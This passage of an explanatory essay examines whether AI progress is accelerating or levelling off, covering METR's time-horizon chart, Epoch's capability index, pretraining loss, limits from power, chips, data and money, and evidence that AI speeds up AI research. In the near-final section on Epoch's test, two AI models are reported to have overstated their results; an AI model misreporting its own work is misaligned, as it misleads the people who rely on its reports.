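3. Another four years would bring a similar increase in computing power and efficiency, and a similar jump in ability.
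4. It was therefore plausible that AI would reach AGI by 2027.

The first premise is about measurable quantities. The forum commenter cites a similar estimate from Epoch AI for algorithms, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. But computing power is more like an engine's horsepower than a car's speed. We can calculate from physics how much speed a car gains from extra power, but we have no comparable theory of how much ability AI gains from each tenfold increase.

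*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* disputes the inference from computing power to ability. An extra mile per hour is the same amount of speed at 30 mph as at 300, but nobody has shown that the gap between a preschooler and a high-school student is an amount of anything, or that adding the same amount again would produce an AI researcher. *Bits In, Bits Out* similarly criticizes METR's chart, saying it rests on a small number of narrow programming tasks and a dubious analogy with human working time. It also says that AI's reliability has barely improved on many tasks. Reliability has clearly improved on METR's own tasks, where the time horizon at 80 percent reliability has grown nearly as fast as the one at 50 percent.

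The psychologist Steven Pinker goes further and objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity, because any system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander replies that AI models' abilities tend to rise together in practice. He cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80 percent of the variation in models' test scores. He also says that a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person, even though "bigger" can mean taller, wider or heavier.

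Alexander's cruise ship shows that we can sometimes rank things without a unit, but we can't tell from a ranking how fast something is growing. Suppose four successive models score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on a test, which is exponential growth. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the scores into 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is linear growth. Subtracting the reciprocal of each original score from 1 gives 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and growth is levelling off. All three versions put the models in the same order, so if only the order means anything, we can't say whether AI's ability is growing exponentially or approaching a plateau. The critics' objection therefore applies to people who see a slowdown as much as to Aschenbrenner.

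It matters much less when the question is whether AI will reach a certain level, because we can test whether an AI can prove a particular theorem or finish a month-long project. But the results will differ from one kind of work to another, and school grades or a single line marked "human level" hide those differences. While one AI was solving the Navier–Stokes problem, expert reviewers were rejecting research papers written by other AI agents, according to *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026).

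*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as writing that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources spent on it. On that view, each equal step in intelligence costs several times as much as the last, a steeper rise than drag causes for aircraft. Altman is optimistic because he thinks the value of each step grows even faster. For airliners, the value of each extra mile per hour fell, as Lundberg showed, so airlines stopped pursuing higher speeds. Whether the same happens with AI depends as much on what people will pay for the next improvement as on what it costs.

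### A disagreement about history

Fisher and Severini think both sides of the debate over whether AI will transform society rely too much on general beliefs about history. In their account, the debate depends on whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and whether technology as a whole tends to speed up, advance steadily or stagnate. They don't think science can settle any of these questions. They put the heavier burden of proof on those who expect a transformation, because those people have to be right about all three.

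Their examples show how badly such beliefs can go wrong. The historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling, inferred a law of accelerating progress from this, and extended it to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil extends his own law back to the Big Bang.

Forecasts for the next five years are different because researchers can test rules for extending trends on old data, as Farmer and Lafond did, and METR can check its trend line against each new model. A dispute that looks philosophical may also depend on facts. The difference between Lundberg's forecast and Boeing's, for example, depended on costs and time saved. Fisher and Severini do not discuss aircraft speed, where historical evidence was more useful than they allow.

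They also warn that believing in progress can help bring it about, because companies and governments that think AGI is inevitable will race to build it first. The chip industry's shared roadmap partly supports this. Supersonic airliners are a counterexample, because heavy spending by the British, French, American and Soviet governments didn't create enough passenger demand to pay for them.

### Fast progress with slow effects

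Narayanan and Kapoor now argue mostly about how quickly AI will change society, and much less about whether it will stop improving. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they expected AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades. But they also described a future with AI far more advanced than today's, and did not claim that progress would end there. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that readers who took the disappointing launch of GPT-5 as support for their view might have misunderstood that view.

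Kapoor and colleagues are more explicit in their November 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect the effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. In one of their examples, AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials take years, so patients will wait unless somebody also speeds up the trials.

Jet travel shows that a technology's effects can keep growing after its capability stops improving. Airliners stopped getting faster around 1960, yet most of the growth in flying came afterwards. In *We need to go beyond the web*, a reply to Cegłowski, Lemire (2015) notes that air fares had halved in real terms over a few decades. The world's airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and more than 4 billion in 2019. This growth came from larger aircraft, cheaper tickets and new airports, all of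 which took time. Someone in 1970 who correctly predicted that airliners would get no faster would have been badly wrong to conclude that aviation had finished changing the world.

Zvi applies similar reasoning to AI in *The Three AI Pills*. He argues that even if AI never improved again, today's AI would have effects as large as the internet's, because most people have not yet learned what it can do. AI can also spread faster than jets did, since a company can offer a new model to millions of people without building runways. But many of the delays that Kapoor and colleagues describe are in hospitals, courts and regulators, and better software alone doesn't remove them. Kapoor and colleagues are less sure what would happen if AI began to automate AI research. They plan to keep testing whether it can, and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers, which suggests that AI can't yet do the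 open-ended part of the research.

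## What could level off the growth of AI, and what do the measurements show?

As of late 2026, the three best-known measures of AI progress were all still improving at their latest readings: METR's time horizon, an index of test scores, and how accurately models predict text. But the timing and size of the speed-up differ between them, and each has its own weaknesses.

### Where METR's series ended

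METR added the last point to its original series on 8 May 2026, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and gave no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so it needs some tasks that the model usually fails. The longest tasks in the test took people about 30 hours, and the best models had begun to solve those too. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 to 66 hours. At the recent pace, models would take about sixteen months to progress from the bottom of that range to the top.

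Estimates of the pace also vary. If the time horizon doubles every 129 days, it grows about sevenfold a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models, which is more than tenfold a year.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus credits much of the recent gain to tools around the model, such as programs that run and check its code. The source of the gain matters little to someone who wants to know what AI can do now, but it matters for forecasting because improvements to tools could run out sooner than improvements to models.

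Naam compares METR's trend with records of real work inside OpenAI. The length of task that AI could handle there with 80 percent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than in extrapolations of METR's chart. Four months at one company is a short record, but these figures are closer than METR's to a vehicle's service speed, meaning its speed in regular use.

### Why a tenfold increase can be easy or hard

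METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian checked this assumption against the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks.

1. They estimated how hard each task was for AI from which AIs solved it.
2. They fitted a flexible curve to show how this difficulty rises with the time people need.
3. They used the curve to work out each AI's time horizon again.

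The curve rises fairly steadily except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat and a tenfold increase means much less than elsewhere. It also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's formula did, mostly for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

Speed has no such flat stretch, because the same drag formula applies at any speed well below the speed of sound. But no law connects how long a task takes a person with how hard it is for AI, so researchers have to estimate the connection from the tasks they have.

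The flat stretch matters less for recent results, because the best models passed 30 minutes in late 2024 and the curve is close to a straight line above that length. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each AI without converting it into time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's time horizons almost exactly. METR's chart therefore seems to track ability on these tasks well, even where the task lengths it implies are misleading.

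They also found that when an AI tried the same task several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83 percent of cases. A formula like METR's would predict about 60 percent if the attempts were independent. Repeated attempts therefore add less information than independent ones would, which is another reason for caution. METR saw the same pattern with GPT-5, which always solved about a third of the tasks lasting an hour and a half to three hours and never solved another third.

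### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Todd counts 37 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(a(C − D)), where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The researchers estimate C, D and a from the scores. They can compare models that never took the same test if other models link their tests.

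In this formula, the odds of success are e^(a(C − D)), so a steady rise in C multiplies them by the same factor every year. If the odds triple each year from a starting score of 10 percent, the score rises to 25, 50, 75 and then 90 percent, which is an S-curve, while the ECI rises in a straight line. The ECI is therefore a kind of envelope curve over benchmarks, and it can keep rising only if researchers keep writing harder ones.

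Epoch reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. In its 11 November newsletter, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous best and above the earlier trend. This is a strong reason to doubt that a plateau had already begun, but one model's score isn't enough to show that the trend has become steeper.

Epoch AI also tested whether progress had sped up earlier by fitting several curve shapes to four measures of ability. Progress on three of them accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. A single straight line best fit the fourth, which is based on a test called WeirdML V2. That test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. The acceleration may therefore be limited to the kinds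 of work that developers train for.

### Pretraining loss

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text, called a token, during pretraining. Its *loss* is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 0.69 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of one half. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports losses on a fixed sample of the company's own code: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model with which the company began producing major results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 37, 40 and 47 percent.

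*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two joined lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI expects new abilities to appear at a loss of around 0.69. Reaching that level from 0.76 would take about five months at the new rate and more than three years at the old one.

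The factor of seven is uncertain. It is based on only 13 models, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimates range from four to ten, depending on how it fits the trend. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI didn't correct for the change, the new tokens could have hidden some progress before 2026 and made the later speed-up look larger.

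The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a simpler explanation, that OpenAI was catching up. It had reportedly failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. A fall from 0.99 to 0.76 over roughly four years averages 0.06 a year, less than half the recent rate, and that average might be the better number to extrapolate. Anthropic's results fit this explanation fairly well. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, and its speed-up since then is less clear than OpenAI's.

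Loss also leaves out much of what has made AI more capable. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The table uses figures from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

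| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

From GPT-4o to o3, loss barely moved while the ECI score rose 22 points. Someone who followed only loss would have concluded in 2025 that progress had leveled off. In 2026 loss fell faster, but the ECI didn't speed up to match. Techkoll reports a possible explanation from METR researchers, that models also differ in how well they use a long written answer to work through a problem, which loss doesn't measure.

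Loss has a floor, because nobody can predict every token with certainty, but OpenAI doesn't know where that floor is. The loss curve will flatten as models approach it. OpenAI expects small reductions in loss near the floor to bring large gains in ability, so AI might keep improving even after loss has clearly leveled off.

### How much larger can training runs get?

Developers have improved AI partly by using more computing power. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024) estimates the largest training run that each of four limits would allow in 2030. The last column of the table shows when training runs would reach each of those sizes if, starting from GPT-4, they kept growing fourfold a year, the trend the paper identified.

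| Limit | Type | Largest run in 2030 (operations) | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power | Practical | 2 × 10²⁹ | Late 2029 |
| Chip production | Practical | 9 × 10²⁹ | Late 2030 |
| Training data | Physical for human text, practical for other data | 2 × 10³⁰ | Mid-2031 |
| Delays within a run | Physical | 3 × 10³¹ | Mid-2033 |

The delays arise because a model processes data in a fixed sequence of steps, which adding chips doesn't shorten, and because signals take time to travel between chips. Companies can raise the other limits by building power stations and factories, so the dates are rough, and each estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

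If training compute had grown fourfold a year since GPT-4, the largest runs would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ operations by late 2026. Many developers are well below that level. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家. A developer now at 10²⁶ could increase its training compute fourfold a year until about 2032, when it would reach the estimated power limit.

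Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) explains why training runs stopped growing so quickly. GPT-5 used less pretraining computing power than GPT-4.5, partly because developers had found less compute-intensive ways to improve a model and partly because data centres take years to build. The improvement in AI since then is poor evidence that AI can keep improving for long without larger training runs, because developers may have used up some of these methods and still need the data centres.

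### Power

Power is a practical limit because new power lines and gas turbines can take years to get, even though the world can generate far more electricity than AI uses. Sevilla and colleagues expected that by 2030 companies could supply 2 to 45 gigawatts to a training run spread across several sites. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. *Scaling Intelligence* (Epoch AI and EPRI, 2025) projected that the largest runs would need 4 to 16 gigawatts by then. These ranges overlap so much that power could stop the trend before 2030 or not at all this decade.

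Developers can also get around a slow grid, for instance by installing their own generators. This makes power more expensive, but the higher price is unlikely to stop growth suddenly.

### Chips and memory

Joshua You of Epoch AI told *Transformer* that a training run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 GPUs. OpenAI had about 500,000 in early 2025, but it also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Making training runs a hundred times larger every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You considers unrealistic. A hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible, but would still require capacity to grow nearly fivefold each year.

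Memory is the more immediate shortage. The market researcher IDC estimates that AI orders and supply agreements take up about half of available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). AI's share can therefore double only once more, after which its memory supply can't grow faster than total production. Phone and computer makers are already competing for the rest, and IDC expects their shipments to fall in 2026 and 2027. This practical limit already raises costs, but new factories can ease it.

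An earlier forecast about memory shows how hard it is to predict when such a limit will take effect. In 2023, Asterisk calculated that if the speed of moving data between memory and processors limited training, training runs could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. It said GPT-5 would arrive in 2040 in that scenario, but OpenAI released it in August 2025.

Asterisk's calculation assumed that memory speed would keep growing by about 19 percent a year, its rate over the previous twenty years, but Nvidia's Rubin nearly tripled it in one generation. OpenAI also improved its models without relying only on larger pretraining runs. Asterisk had mentioned faster memory and more efficient training as possible ways around the limit, so its error resembles those made about Moore's law.

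### Training data

The supply of text is the firmest of the limits if models can learn only from human writing, because people have written a finite amount. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens and projected that developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

The demand for data grows more slowly than the size of training runs, as a short calculation shows.

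1. Training a model with N adjustable numbers on D tokens takes about 6ND operations.
2. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the best use of a fixed amount of computing power is about 20 tokens for each adjustable number, so N is D/20.
3. The run therefore takes 6 × (D/20) × D, or 0.3D², operations.
4. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 18 trillion tokens, and 300 trillion tokens are enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁸.

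A developer whose training runs use 10²⁶ operations could make them about 270 times larger before using the whole stock of text once. At fourfold growth a year, that would take four years. Many developers would reach the limit sooner because they train smaller models, which are cheaper to run, on more text.

Developers can supplement human text with images, recordings and AI-written text. Reinforcement learning also produces its own data when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Checkable tasks can't replace human text in every field, so a shortage of data would probably slow AI's progress in law or history sooner than in programming.

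### Money

AI companies are borrowing more to pay for chips and data centres. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank of England warned that many of the financing deals are circular, so trouble at one company could spread to the others.

Anthropic took in $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, but it had promised about $895 billion in future spending, as Fortune reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that quarter's rate, the commitments equal thirteen years of revenue, so they make sense only if revenue keeps rising steeply.

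Revenue can't grow twelvefold a year for long. Two more years at that rate would bring Anthropic's revenue to about $10 trillion a year, roughly 8 percent of world output. Moore's calculation for chip sales showed a similar limit. Anthropic's growth has already slowed from 144 percent in one quarter to 47 percent in the next, although 47 percent a quarter is still nearly fivefold a year.

Money is a practical limit that could slow AI's growth before any other does, because lenders can stop lending even faster than air forces stopped pursuing speed records. AI already has many paying customers, so a fall in borrowing would probably slow the growth of spending more than it would reduce existing services. But much of the planned construction depends on future customers.

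### Research effort

Moore's law continued only because chip companies kept adding researchers. If AI research also gets harder as it advances, developers will need ever more researchers, and they can't train or hire skilled people as fast as they can buy chips. This is another practical limit, but it's unclear when it would slow progress because nobody has measured how quickly AI research is getting harder.

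AI might remove this limit by doing some of the research. Aviation has no real precedent, since a faster aircraft doesn't help anyone design the next one. Computers helped engineers design better chips, but only alongside a growing number of human researchers.

Whether such help can sustain itself depends on two quantities. Let A be the level of the technology and R the research effort.

1. Suppose the growth rate of A is proportional to R / A^β, where β measures how quickly research gets harder.
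2. Suppose AI raises the effective research effort in proportion to A^λ, with no increase in the number of people.
3. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β).
4. If λ is larger than β, growth keeps speeding up. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth slows unless companies add more researchers.

For chips, density grew by 35 percent a year while research effort grew by 7 percent, which implies a β of about 0.22, meaning that each doubling of density required about 17 percent more research effort to keep up the pace. If AI research got harder at the same rate, AI would have to add more than 17 percent to effective research effort with each doubling of its own ability. This may be harder than it sounds, because "ability" has no natural unit and researchers also need chips to run experiments. If the supply of chips grows slowly, each extra researcher,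 human or AI, will add less than the one before.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and published its report on 5 November 2026. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI, including those of unreleased models, had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

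Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI. If both numbers are right, then without that help Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but METR didn't think they could account for how long it had lasted.

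The 80 percent is much less certain than the speed-up itself. In the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR also warned that the index covers easily verified tasks, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

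The blogger nostalgebraist proposes another cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning training, and few people credited AI assistants for that. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount a year later. If Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI, its growth would show the same single change of slope. This is a serious alternative, and the public scores alone can't rule it out.

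Another reanalysis, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), finds a smaller speed-up. It redraws METR's chart and finds that a one-time jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits quite well. A one-time jump would be progress, but it would not be a reason to expect faster growth in future.

Researchers' own reports are weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these answers little weight. A researcher who becomes much faster may only end up waiting for experiments to finish. Anthropic also reports that contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that this implies each researcher is more than twice as productive, but still far less than 12 times.

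OpenAI attributes most of its 2026 improvement in loss to long-term research and more computing power, and a smaller part to automation. It says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models, and it considers a sudden large increase in pretraining discoveries conceivable as early as 2027.

Direct tests of AI as a researcher have been less impressive. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

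METR measured the cost of progress in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1 percent improvement, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record. At the human rate, $10,000 would produce an improvement of about 4 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent, while two older models made no real progress. The AIs were cheaper than people only for budgets of at most $3,300.

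These tests are compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic, where people still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant. An assistant that writes code and runs experiments could double a company's pace without contributing any important ideas. But the tests suggest that a shortage of good ideas could still hold AI research back, though the newest models tested are already several months old.

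METR (2026) notes that faster progress shows up only after developers have finished a more capable model, so published scores lag behind progress inside the companies. A single improvement in research, whether from AI assistants or from reasoning training, would make Anthropic's line steeper but keep it straight. If AI's help grows with each model, the line should keep getting steeper. Both remain possible, because there is only about a year of data since the change. METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would stop Anthropic's progress within 12 months, but it said it had little confidence in that conclusion, and it had changed its view of possible obstacles several times during the investigation.
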